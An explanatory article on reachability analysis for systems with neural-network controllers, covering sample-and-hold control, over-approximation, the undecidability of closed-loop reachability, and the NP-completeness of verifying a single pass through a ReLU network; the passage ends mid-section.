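# Reachability analysis of systems controlled by neural networks: worst-case complexity and practical performance

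## What does it mean to compute the reachable states of a system with a learned controller?

Reachability analysis computes all the states that a dynamical system can enter from a given set of starting states. A state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as a car's position, speed and acceleration. Engineers use the method mostly to prove safety. If the computed set contains no dangerous state, the system never enters one from any of those starting states. The idea comes from model checking, the automatic proof of properties of digital systems. Research on model checking began in the early 1980s. According to Althoff, Frehse and Girard (2021) in *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis*, the idea spread to continuous physical systems in the 1990s.

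A more recent branch of reachability analysis deals with systems controlled by neural networks. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) notes that such systems are common in drone flight, self-driving vehicles and legged robots. The network's control law is learned in training, not written by hand. Training sets the network's weights, often thousands of them, and a person cannot tell from the weights what the network will output in an untested state.

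### The control loop

The physical system under control is the *plant*. Its motion follows a differential equation,

dx/dt = f(x, u),

in which x is the state, u is the control input (a torque, a thrust, an acceleration command) and f comes from the physics of the system. Some analyses use a difference equation instead, which gives the state at the next time step directly from the present state and input.

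The *controller*, here a feedforward neural network N, takes the state as its input and supplies u. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) gives the usual definition of such a network. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies an activation function to the sum. Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the outputs of the layer before it. In a *ReLU network*, the activation function of the hidden layers is ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If a ReLU neuron's sum is zero or more, the neuron is active and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero.

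A digital controller does not act continuously. It reads the state at fixed intervals of length δ and keeps its output constant in between, an arrangement known as *sample-and-hold*:

u(t) = N(x(iδ)) for iδ ≤ t < (i+1)δ, with i = 0, 1, 2, …

Xiang and Johnson (2018), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*, give the practical reason for updating the control input only at discrete times, which is that a network needs some time to compute its output. The usual model ignores this computing time and assumes that the input computed from the state at sampling time iδ takes effect at once, as Chen (2022) explains in *Functional Overapproximation for Neural-Network Controlled Systems*.

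Holding the controller's output constant between samples can change whether the system meets its safety requirement. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest results of a yearly comparison in which developers run their verification tools on a shared set of problems. In one problem, a pendulum's angle has to stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. Three tools proved that the sampled controller meets this requirement. The fourth, immrax, models the network as reacting continuously, and under that assumption the same controller fails because a run from one corner of the initial set enters the safe range too late.

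### What there is to prove

A verification problem includes a plant, a controller, an *initial set* of states in which the system may start, and an *unsafe set* that the system must avoid, a *goal set* that it must reach, or both. It usually also includes a *time horizon*, the period over which the requirement applies.

A navigation problem from the same competition has all of these. A robot starts at rest, with each of its two coordinates between 2.9 and 3.1. The goal is a square of side 1 around the origin. An obstacle fills the square where both coordinates are between 1 and 2, which is on the straight line to the goal. The robot must avoid the obstacle for all 6 seconds and be in the goal square at the end. Its controller acts every 0.2 seconds, so the network runs 30 times.

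Missing the obstacle is an *avoid* property, which means that no trajectory may ever be in the unsafe set. Entering a goal is a *reach* property. As Akinwande and colleagues define it, every trajectory must be in the goal set at some step within the horizon, but different trajectories may get there at different steps.

To state this exactly, write ξ(t, x₀) for the state at time t of a system that started in x₀, and X₀ for the initial set. The *reachable set* at time t is

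Reach_t(X₀) = { ξ(t, x₀) : x₀ in X₀ },

and the reachable set over a period is the union of these sets for all times in the period. Where the plant is also subject to disturbances, such as wind, the set includes the outcome of every disturbance within stated bounds. An avoid property holds exactly when the reachable set over the horizon has no point in common with the unsafe set.

It matters whether the time horizon is bounded. Schilling and Zimmermann leave it unbounded, asking whether the system can start in some initial state and be in a target state after some number of steps, however large. Most tools answer only the bounded version. Chen and Sankaranarayanan defend that restriction in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, arguing that failures often occur within a known time if they occur at all, and that a model with uncertain, time-varying parameters may not stay valid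 forever.

### A system with one neuron

The smallest useful example has a single number x as its state. The plant is dx/dt = u, the controller is u = −0.5·ReLU(x), and the sampling interval is one time unit. Since u stays constant for one unit, x changes by exactly u in that time, so

next state = x − 0.5·ReLU(x).

Let the initial set be the interval [−1, 1]. The ReLU neuron is *unstable* on this set, meaning it is active for some states and inactive for others, so the calculation has two cases.

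If x is between −1 and 0, the neuron outputs 0 and the next state is x, so this case contributes the interval [−1, 0].

If x is between 0 and 1, the neuron outputs x and the next state is x − 0.5x = 0.5x. This case contributes [0, 0.5].

The exact next set is the union of the two, [−1, 0.5], because the controller halves positive states and leaves negative ones unchanged. This is the reachable set *at* time 1. Over the whole period from 0 to 1, the reachable set is still [−1, 1], because states near 1 take time to decrease.

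### Why simulation is not enough

A simulation of this system from 0.8 ends at 0.4, and one from −0.3 stays where it is. A thousand such runs give a thousand points of the next set but leave out infinitely many others. These gaps are harmless with one neuron, because the function is simple enough to see what happens between the points, but a real plant and network are too complex for that, so simulation can miss rare behaviour.

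Chen and Sankaranarayanan illustrate this with a small system that switches between four modes, each with its own differential equations. Only 6 of 5,000 simulations from random starting points entered one particular mode. If that is the true rate, an engineer who ran only 500 simulations would more likely than not have missed that mode. They also report more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method found quite easily.

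Computing the reachable set removes the gaps, but the exact set can rarely be computed. Xiang and Johnson call the exact output set of a typical network "extremely difficult" to compute, since networks are large and nonlinear. Most differential equations also have no exact solution formula. Tools therefore compute an *over-approximation*, a set with a simpler shape that is guaranteed to contain the reachable set and may contain more. A tutorial by Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, opens with a problem much like the one above. The state is again a single number in [−1, 1], but the network has two hidden layers of 16 ReLU neurons. The verifier returns guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the next state.

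An over-approximation can prove that a system is safe, but not that it is unsafe. Suppose that in the one-neuron system every state above 0.7 is unsafe at the next step. A tool that computes the over-approximation [−1, 0.6] proves that the system is safe at that step, because the true reachable set lies inside this interval. A cruder result of [−1, 0.8] would be inconclusive, since the states between 0.7 and 0.8 might be reachable or might be an artefact of the approximation. (They are an artefact, because the exact set ends at 0.5.) Similarly, if the whole over-approximation at some time lies inside the goal set, so does the true reachable set.

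### Three verdicts

A tool therefore reports *verified* if it has proved the property, *falsified* if it has shown a violation (normally by producing a run that breaks the requirement), and *unknown* if it has done neither. A method is *sound* if its "safe" verdict is never wrong, and *complete* if it always reaches a verdict. Over-approximation is sound by construction but not complete on its own, as the interval [−1, 0.8] shows.

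An over-approximation of the reachable set also cannot prove a violation on its own, because the part that overlaps the unsafe set may contain only states the system never reaches. Tools therefore search for violations separately. CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If one of them breaks the specification, CORA repeats that run with guaranteed error bounds before it reports a violation. It does this because ordinary simulations contain numerical error and, as Sasaki and colleagues put it, "are not sound".

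A result of "unknown" means that the analysis proved the system neither safe nor unsafe. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe an automatic insulin pump controlled by a conventional algorithm rather than a neural network. For one setting of the algorithm, the reachable set proves that the patient's blood glucose stays below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours. For another setting, the analysis could not prove this bound, but the patient's glucose might still never exceed it. In the 2026 competition, CORA returned "unknown" for one controller of a double pendulum. CROWN-Reach, a tool from the University of Illinois, verified the same controller by dividing the initial set into 225 parts and analysing each separately.

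### One pass or the whole loop

Much of the research on verifying neural networks addresses a narrower problem, *open-loop verification*. This checks whether the output of a single pass through the network stays within given limits for all inputs in a given set, with no plant involved. *Closed-loop verification* checks the network and plant together over many control steps. Each kind has its own annual competition.

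An aircraft collision-avoidance system shows the difference between open-loop and closed-loop questions. Its networks take the relative altitude of another aircraft, the pilot's own climb rate and the time left before the two aircraft meet, and they score nine possible instructions such as "do not climb". An open-loop question concerns only a network's outputs, such as whether it ever scores "do not climb" highest within some range of inputs. Whether the two aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten seconds is a closed-loop question, because the answer depends on how the pilot responds, where that puts the aircraft and which instruction the networks output next.

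In the one-neuron system, open-loop analysis gives the exact range of the controller's output, which is [−0.5, 0] when x lies in [−1, 1]. This range alone does not determine the next reachable set, because that set also depends on which output u goes with which state x. Here, the controller brakes hardest when x is largest. The set computed in the first step is the input to the second, so any error in it carries over.

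### Decidable, NP and the worst case

Computer scientists measure how hard such answers are to compute by studying whole classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is *decidable* if some algorithm answers every instance correctly after finitely many steps. No such algorithm exists for an undecidable problem, however much time and memory one allows.

The important distinction among decidable problems is how fast the running time grows with the input size n. *Polynomial* growth, such as n³, is usually manageable, but *exponential* growth, such as 2ⁿ, usually isn't. For n = 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes n³ steps in a millisecond but needs about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

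*NP* is the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a Boolean formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. A proposed setting is easy to check, even though finding one may be hard. The *NP-complete* problems are the hardest in NP. Every problem in NP can be translated quickly into each of them, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe that no such algorithm exists, but this conjecture, P ≠ NP, remains unproved. An algebraic relative, VP ≠ VNP, became a theorem in November 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs on the same day. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes in *I've been drinking wine in my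 kitchen* that the field had regarded it as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

*PSPACE* is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. It contains all of NP, because a program can try each candidate piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same memory.

These terms all describe the *worst case*, the longest time an algorithm needs on any input of a given size. A single family of hard inputs is enough to make the worst case exponential, even if those inputs never arise in practice. Similarly, undecidability means that no single algorithm can decide every instance, but many particular instances may still have short proofs.

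A *linear program*, by contrast, is an easy problem, which computers solve in polynomial time. The task is to find real numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, or that maximise or minimise a linear expression subject to such a list. Each of the two cases in the one-neuron calculation is a linear program. With the neuron active, the task is to maximise 0.5x subject to 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and the answer is 0.5, at x = 1. Networks are hard because of the number of cases. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that the reachability question for a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete.

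Reachability is even harder in theory for the closed loop. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that, without a time horizon, it is undecidable even when the plant only turns the control input into the next state. Yet in the 2026 competition, the tool JuliaReach took 0.492 seconds to verify a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. It proved that, from every starting position and speed in the initial set, the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds, or 50 control steps, after the car in front starts to brake. The puzzle is why a kind of problem that no algorithm can solve in general can be solved so quickly in a case like this.

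## Can any algorithm decide safety for every learned controller?

No algorithm can decide safety for every learned controller if the number of control steps is unlimited. This follows from Schilling and Zimmermann's proof that no algorithm can decide reachability for all systems controlled by ReLU networks, even when linear inequalities describe the initial and target states. If the target states are the unsafe ones, the system is safe exactly when it can never reach them, so an algorithm that decided safety would also decide reachability.

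Earlier work had derived undecidability from the plant. *ReachNN* (2019), for example, argued that systems with a neural controller are at least as expressive as nonlinear continuous systems, for which reachability is undecidable even without a controller. That left open whether a simple enough plant would make the problem solvable. Schilling and Zimmermann chose a trivial plant, which copies the control input into the state:

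next state = u = N(x).

All the difficulty then comes from running the network repeatedly on its own output.

### Two-counter machines

The proof starts from a different problem that is known to be undecidable. A *two-counter machine* is a very simple computer. Its memory consists of two counters, c₀ and c₁, which hold whole numbers of any size from zero upwards, and a program counter, pc, which holds the number of the current line. Its program uses four kinds of instruction:

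- INC(i) adds 1 to counter i and moves to the next line.
- DEC(i) subtracts 1 from counter i, unless it is already zero, and moves to the next line.
- JZ(i, m) jumps to line m if counter i is zero, and otherwise moves to the next line.
- STOP, always the last line, ends the run.

The machine starts on line 0 with both counters at zero. It can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can, given a suitable encoding of the data. The *halting problem* is to decide whether a given program ever reaches STOP. Schilling and Zimmermann cite Marvin Minsky's 1967 textbook for the theorem that no algorithm can decide this for every two-counter machine.

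The underlying argument goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program halts. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "never halts". H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

### Building the machine from ReLU neurons

Schilling and Zimmermann construct a network that executes one instruction per pass. It takes pc, c₀ and c₁ as inputs and outputs their values after the instruction. The control system's state is then the machine's memory, and each control step is one step of the program.

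The network first has to detect which line the machine is on. For each line number ℓ, a small group of neurons (a "gadget") computes

h = ReLU(pc − ℓ + 1)

a = ReLU(h − 2·ReLU(h − 1)).

If pc equals ℓ, then h = 1 and a = 1. If pc is smaller, h and a are both 0. If pc is larger, h is at least 2, so the expression inside the outer ReLU, 2 − h, is at most 0 and a is again 0. Therefore a is 1 on line ℓ and 0 on every other line.

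A second gadget for each line carries out the instruction, with a as its on-off switch. For counter 0, the following formulas give the right values:

- INC(0): new c₀ = c₀ + a, and new pc = pc + a.
- DEC(0): new c₀ = ReLU(c₀ − a), and new pc = pc + a.
- JZ(0, m): new pc = pc + a + (m − ℓ − 1)·ReLU(a − c₀).

In the jump formula, ReLU(a − c₀) is 1 only if the machine is on line ℓ and c₀ is zero. In that case pc becomes ℓ + 1 + (m − ℓ − 1), which is m.

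When a gadget's switch a is 0, the gadget passes its inputs on unchanged. All the gadgets run in parallel, and at most one changes its inputs. A program with k lines needs k − 1 instruction gadgets, because STOP needs none. The output layer adds up their results and subtracts the k − 2 surplus copies of the input, which leaves the new memory contents. On the STOP line every switch is 0, so the state stays the same from then on.

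The initial set is the single state (0, 0, 0), and the target set contains all states in which pc is the number of the STOP line. The control system reaches its target exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that decided reachability for every such system would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

### A three-line program in the loop

Take the program

0: INC(0)

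1: JZ(1, 0)

2: STOP

and write a₀ and a₁ for the switches of lines 0 and 1. The network computes

new pc = pc + a₀ + a₁ − 2·ReLU(a₁ − c₁)

new c₀ = c₀ + a₀

new c₁ = c₁.

With states in the order (pc, c₀, c₁), the run is

(0, 0, 0) → (1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (1, 2, 0) → (0, 2, 0) → …

In the second step, for instance, a₁ is 1 and c₁ is 0, so the new pc is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Counter 1 never changes, so the machine jumps back every time and never reaches line 2. If line 2 represents a crash, the system is safe.

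Replacing line 1 with JZ(0, 0), which tests the other counter, changes only which counter feeds one neuron in the network. The last term of the first formula becomes −2·ReLU(a₁ − c₀). In the state (1, 1, 0) this term is zero, so the next state is (2, 1, 0) and the system has crashed after two steps.

The first program is easy to prove safe. The conditions "c₁ is 0" and "pc is 0 or 1" hold at the start, and every step preserves them. But any sound tool, however much its developers improve it, must answer "unknown" or run forever on some other systems.

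### How simple the network can be

Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem remains undecidable even under strong restrictions on the network's architecture. It is undecidable even with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers, integer weights and a single initial state. A longer program makes the layers wider but adds no further layers.

One hidden layer is also enough. The modified network computes all seven layers of the original, counting the output layer, in parallel. In each control step, the plant carries each layer's result to the next layer, so seven control steps reproduce one pass through the original network. Seven extra state variables hold a single 1 that moves along one place per step, and a state counts as a target only when this marker shows that a full round is complete. However, the number of inputs and outputs now grows with the program.

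### Hybrid automata and recurrent networks

Theorists had found the same limit in other control systems long before. A *hybrid automaton* is a model that switches between a finite number of modes, each with its own differential equations, as a thermostat switches between heating and cooling. In *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?*, Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) looked for the boundary between solvable and unsolvable cases.

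Henzinger and colleagues gave an algorithm that decides safety for *initialized rectangular automata* using only polynomial memory. In each mode of these automata, every variable's rate of change stays within fixed bounds, and a variable is reset whenever a mode switch changes its bounds. Safety is undecidable for a slightly different model, in which the variables are clocks that all run at the same speed, except for one stopwatch that can pause. In the lecture slides *Reachability analysis*, Mitra explains that the undecidability proof for rectangular automata without the reset rule also starts from two-counter machines.

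Hybrid automata compute by switching between modes. A neural controller can compute on its own, so simplifying the plant does not make safety decidable. Researchers studying recurrent networks, which feed their own output back as input, already knew this in a different form. Heikki Hyötyniemi encoded two-counter machines in such networks in 1996. Schilling and Zimmermann call the value of their own encoding "mainly pedagogical".

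### Finding violations is easier than proving safety

A problem is *semi-decidable* if some algorithm always stops with "yes" when the answer is yes, but may run forever when it is no. Reachability is semi-decidable when there is a single initial state and a computer can calculate the plant's steps exactly, because an algorithm can simulate the system and stop if it enters the target set. A set with infinitely many initial states needs a different method, because no algorithm can simulate them one by one.

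For piecewise-linear systems, an algorithm can compute with whole sets of states. A ReLU network maps a polyhedron (a set described by linear inequalities) to a finite union of polyhedra. If the plant does the same, the algorithm can compute the exact set of states after each step and compare it with the target.

Schilling and Zimmermann prove a more general result using automata that read infinite strings. A real number written in binary is an infinite string of digits with a sign and a point, and an automaton can read several numbers in parallel with their points aligned. A *Büchi automaton* has finitely many states and accepts a string if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often while reading it. Sälzer, Alsmann, Bruse and Lange had shown that every ReLU network has a Büchi automaton that accepts exactly the strings encoding an input and the network's output for it.

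If the plant has such an automaton too, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Join the automata of network and plant into one that describes a single control step.
2. Chain k copies together to describe k steps.
3. Restrict the first state to the initial set and the last state to the target set.
4. Check whether the resulting automaton accepts any string at all, which is decidable. If it does, the target is reachable. If not, increase k by one and repeat.

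The method covers plants that switch between finitely many linear rules at fixed time steps, which can model the dynamics of adaptive cruise control. It also covers the plant that copies its input, so safety is at best semi-decidable for this class.

For these plants, no algorithm can prove every safe system safe, although one can eventually find every violation. If an algorithm could prove every safe system safe, the problem would be decidable, because we could run it alongside the search for violations and one of the two would always finish.

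### Sigmoid networks and an open problem

Safety is decidable for a single pass through a ReLU network because the network has finitely many activation patterns and each one gives a linear problem. Many controllers instead use the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), or the closely related tanh. These functions are not linear on any interval, so the problem can't be split into a finite list of linear cases in the same way.

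Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2018), in *Verisig*, showed that verifying a single pass through a sigmoid network with rational weights amounts to deciding a formula about real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Alfred Tarski had proved that such formulas are decidable without the exponential function, but the question with it included has been open since the 1950s. Ivanov and colleagues therefore showed that verifying a single pass is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture is true.

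This conjecture from number theory concerns n numbers, none of which is a sum of rational multiples of the others. It states that at least n of the 2n values made up of these numbers and their exponentials satisfy no common polynomial equation with rational coefficients. It matters for algorithms because a computer can show that two numbers differ by calculating enough digits, but no amount of digits proves that they are equal. The conjecture would rule out unexpected equalities. *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field* (Berarducci and Gallinaro, 2026) still assumes it in its new proof of decidability, and in September 2026 *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) still listed decidability as a conjecture.

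For networks with one hidden layer, Ivanov and colleagues need no conjecture. They replace each exponential with a new variable, which turns the formula into one that Tarski's method can decide. This requires e raised to the power of each hidden neuron's bias to be a rational number, and the limits of the input ranges to meet a similar condition. They call these assumptions mild, but taken literally, they exclude almost every stored network, because computers store biases as rational numbers and e raised to a nonzero rational power is always irrational. An engineer would have to shift each bias very slightly to meet the condition.

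Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) that the link with Tarski's problem holds in both directions. They consider networks that may combine ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU. An algorithm that verified a single pass through every such network would settle Tarski's question.

The difficulty comes from requiring an exact answer. If a small error ε is acceptable, the corresponding reachability question for one pass through the network is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. None of these results makes reachability decidable for the unbounded closed loop.

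### What the undecidability proof needs

The two-counter construction requires values of unlimited size, exact arithmetic and an unlimited number of steps, which engineering problems mostly lack.

A counter has to hold arbitrarily large numbers, whereas a car's speed and a robot arm's angle have physical limits, but limiting the values is not enough to make the problem decidable. Schilling and Zimmermann point to a 1991 result by Siegelmann and Sontag, who proved undecidability for networks whose activation function is in effect ReLU cut off at 1. A number between 0 and 1 can still store unlimited information in its digits. To add a binary digit b to the front of the fraction x, a network computes (x + b)/2, which stays between 0 and 1 but is one digit longer. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) also uses real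 numbers as memory in its undecidability proof for ReLU controllers, storing the entire tape of a Turing machine in two of them.

This trick requires exact arithmetic. No sensor measures a position to a thousand digits, and a gust of wind would change most of those digits. Controllers also run on computers with limited precision. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, so the counting program above would repeat the same two states from then on.

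If both size and precision are limited, the system has finitely many states and the problem is decidable in principle. A system with three 32-bit state variables has at most 2⁹⁶ states, so any run must repeat a state within that many steps. Checking one initial state at a billion steps a second could still take 2.5 trillion years. Most verification tools also model the plant with real numbers, so they cannot rely on a finite number of states.

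### What a limit on the number of steps changes

Tools rely mainly on the third restriction, a bounded time horizon. With a piecewise-linear plant, k control steps are equivalent to one pass through a network about k times as deep. A controller with 100 ReLU neurons that runs for 50 steps becomes a network with 5,000 neurons, plus any needed to represent the plant. The number of activation patterns is finite, up to 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ for the controller neurons, so an algorithm can in principle check them all. With a nonlinear plant, tools still have to over-approximate, but the analysis can stop after the last step.

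The difficulty of the bounded problem depends on how large the bound may be. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) studies controllers that are decision trees instead of networks. Such a tree checks a series of conditions of the form "this state variable is at most c" and then outputs a fixed action. Without a time limit, reachability is undecidable for these controllers too, even when the rate of change of the state is just the control input. With a time limit, it is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE.

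Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can guess an initial state and simulate the run from there, storing only the current state and the number of steps so far. To show that the problem is as hard as any in PSPACE, Schilling and colleagues simulate a Turing machine whose tape is no longer than its input. The state variables store the tape, the position of the machine's head and its internal state, and the tree selects the next move. Such a machine may need exponentially many steps, so the proof uses a step limit written in binary, where 20 digits are enough for a limit of one million.

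For ReLU networks, Akintunde and colleagues also found that properties over a fixed number of steps are decidable. Their problem is PSPACE-hard, and their method takes at most exponential time to check the evidence for a violation. Their setting is more general, because the plant may have several possible next states and the properties may distinguish between the resulting futures.

Benchmark problems run for 30 or 50 steps, far fewer than in the PSPACE proof. With so few steps and a piecewise-linear plant, the unrolled network is only moderately larger than the original, and the safety question again concerns a single pass through a network. Fixing the number of steps before verification begins is still standard. *VESPA* (2026), a method for safely adapting decision-tree controllers, does this too.

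Some systems have nevertheless been proved safe for unlimited time. Schilling and colleagues verified a small decision tree that balances a pole on a moving cart. Eventually, the new set of pole angles and angular velocities lay entirely within the sets their tool had already computed. The cart's position and speed do not affect the tree's decisions, so no later step could add new angles or angular velocities, and the pole stays balanced forever. The same check would never succeed on the counting program, which is also safe, because c₀ keeps growing.

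## How hard is a single pass through the network?

Safety is decidable for piecewise-linear plants when the number of steps is bounded, but the remaining question about a single pass through a network is NP-complete.

Sälzer and Lange state the problem as a yes-or-no question. Given a ReLU network, a list of linear inequalities for its inputs and another for its outputs, does some input that satisfies the first list produce an output that satisfies the second? If the second list describes the unsafe outputs, "yes" means that the network can produce an unsafe output.

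### Why the problem is in NP

In the 2017 paper that introduced the verification tool Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues argued that the input itself can serve as the short evidence that NP requires, since a computer can run the network on it and check the result. Sälzer and Lange pointed out that this argument is incomplete, because inputs are real numbers and Katz and colleagues gave no reason why a suitable input should have a manageable number of digits.

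Sälzer and Lange use the activation pattern as evidence instead, which takes one bit per ReLU neuron. A computer checks it as follows:

1. Introduce a variable for the output of every neuron.
2. For each ReLU neuron with weighted sum s and output y, read its bit. If the bit is 1 (active), write down s ≥ 0 and y = s. If it is 0 (inactive), write down s ≤ 0 and y = 0.
3. Add the equations of the output layer and the inequalities for inputs and outputs.
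4. Solve the resulting linear program.

The linear program is about as long as the description of the network, so step 4 takes polynomial time. Any solution contains an input that produces an unsafe output. Conversely, every such input produces some activation pattern, and the linear program for that pattern has a solution. An unsafe output is therefore possible exactly when the linear program for at least one pattern has a solution.

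For example, a one-neuron controller computes u = −0.5·ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], and outputs of −0.4 or less are unsafe. If the neuron is inactive (bit 0), u = 0, which is safe. If it is active (bit 1), its output is y = x, and an unsafe output requires x ≥ 0 and −0.5y ≤ −0.4. The input x = 0.8 satisfies these conditions, so the bit 1 is sufficient evidence for a "yes" answer.

This argument also fills the gap in the older one. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose numbers have reasonably few digits. So whenever an unsafe output is possible, some input that short produces it.

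A single pattern can prove a violation, but a proof of safety has to rule out all patterns, and nobody knows a short way to do that for every network. Complexity theorists call the safety question *co-NP-complete*, partly because there is always short evidence when the answer is "no".

### Turning a formula into a network

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, Sälzer and Lange translate a known NP-complete problem into it. They use *3SAT*, which is satisfiability for formulas made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three variables, or negations of variables, by "or". Their example has four variables and three clauses:

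(X₀ or X₁ or X₂) and (not X₀ or X₁ or not X₂) and (not X₁ or X₂ or X₃).

Every variable becomes an input of the network, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Small groups of neurons then do the work of the logical connectives:

- not(x) = 1 − x
- or(x, y, z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)
- and(c₁, …, cₘ) = c₁ + … + cₘ

If all three inputs of the "or" gadget are 0, the ReLU neuron outputs 1 and the gadget outputs 0. If at least one input is 1, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative and the gadget outputs 1. The "and" gadget counts the satisfied clauses. For the example, the network computes

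y = or(x₀, x₁, x₂) + or(1 − x₀, x₁, 1 − x₂) + or(1 − x₁, x₂, x₃),

and the output specification is y = 3. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives y = 2, because it makes the middle clause false. Changing x₁ to 1 makes all three clauses true and gives y = 3.

So far this works only if the inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. With every input at ½, the three values in each clause add up to 1.5, so every "or" gadget outputs 1. Every clause would then count as satisfied, even in a contradictory formula. Linear inequalities on the inputs cannot prevent this, because any range they allow that contains both 0 and 1 also contains ½.

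Sälzer and Lange therefore attach one more gadget to each input:

bool(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and ½. The gadget's output is 0 only when this distance is ½, which happens at x = 0 and x = 1. The output specification also requires every bool gadget to output 0, so a suitable input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The translation is quick, so the network problem is at least as hard as 3SAT.

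Katz and colleagues had used the same plan with a different gadget,

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

for a small number ε. They stated that for x between 0 and 1, the output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. In fact it always lies there. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, for instance, both terms are 0, so the gadget lets through exactly the inputs it should exclude. Katz and colleagues repaired this part in a 2021 version of their paper, but according to Sälzer and Lange that version still has the gap in the proof of NP membership. Neither error casts doubt on the theorem, which the corrected proof establishes.

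### Very simple networks are hard too

The networks in this proof have several layers and many outputs. One might hope that simpler networks are easier to verify, but Sälzer and Lange show that one hidden layer and one output are enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, they restrict each input to the interval from 0 to 1 and build a network that computes

y = (|x₁ − ½| + … + |xₙ − ½|) − (p₁ + … + pₘ).

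Each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons, and each penalty pⱼ = ReLU(1 − the sum of the three values in clause j) takes one. The first bracket is at most n/2 and reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1. For such inputs, the penalties subtract 1 for every false clause, so y = n/2 is possible exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

For the example formula, this network has 11 ReLU neurons and the target output is 2. The satisfying input (1, 1, 1, 0) gives 2, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives 1, and setting every input to ½ gives 0.

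The problem also stays NP-hard when the weights are restricted. It is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is zero, a fixed negative rational number or a fixed positive one, whatever those two numbers are. It is also NP-hard for pure ReLU networks in which every neuron has at most two inputs with nonzero weight. Most trained networks are far less restricted. Sälzer and Lange conclude that researchers are unlikely to find a practically relevant class of networks with a polynomial-time algorithm.

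That conclusion concerns restrictions on a network's structure and weights. The proofs still need many ReLU neurons and many inputs, and limiting either number changes how hard the problem is.

### Few ReLU neurons

A network with k ReLU neurons has 2ᵏ activation patterns, so an algorithm can solve one linear program for each. With 10 ReLU neurons, that is 1,024 linear programs. Sälzer and Lange note that the problem can therefore be solved in polynomial time when the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit, however many other neurons the network has.

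A real controller usually has too many ReLU neurons for this, but a tool only has to consider both cases for the unstable ones, which are active for some inputs in the set under study and inactive for others. It can replace a neuron that is active for every input in the set with its weighted sum, and one that is always inactive with zero. A controller with 500 neurons, 10 of them unstable, again needs at most 1,024 linear programs.

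### Few inputs

Even when many neurons are unstable, most activation patterns may be impossible. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches between active and inactive along a straight line in the input plane, so for n neurons there are at most n lines. The k-th line crosses the earlier ones in at most k − 1 points, which cut it into at most k pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The lines therefore divide the plane into at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + n) regions, and the activation pattern is constant within each. Three neurons have eight conceivable patterns, but three lines make at most seven regions, so at least one pattern never occurs.

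With d inputs, the lines become hyperplanes, and the largest possible number of regions is

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n neurons. For a fixed d, this grows like nᵈ and not like 2ⁿ.

The unicycle benchmark from the yearly tool competition has four state variables, and its controller has one hidden layer of 500 neurons. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ conceivable patterns, a number with 151 digits. The number of regions is at most

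1 + 500 + 124,750 + 20,708,500 + 2,573,031,125 = 2,593,864,876,

or about 2.6 billion. At a millisecond per linear program, one processor could check them all in 30 days. This is too slow for everyday use, but it is possible.

The figure of 2.6 billion regions covers all possible states. A verification problem concerns only a small set of states, and most of the 500 hyperplanes may not cross it. If only 20 neurons were unstable on that set, it would contain at most 6,196 regions, even though 20 neurons have about a million on/off combinations.

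### Deeper networks

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, give an algorithm that lists the regions of a network with any number of layers. It begins with the whole input space as a single region and takes the hidden layers in order:

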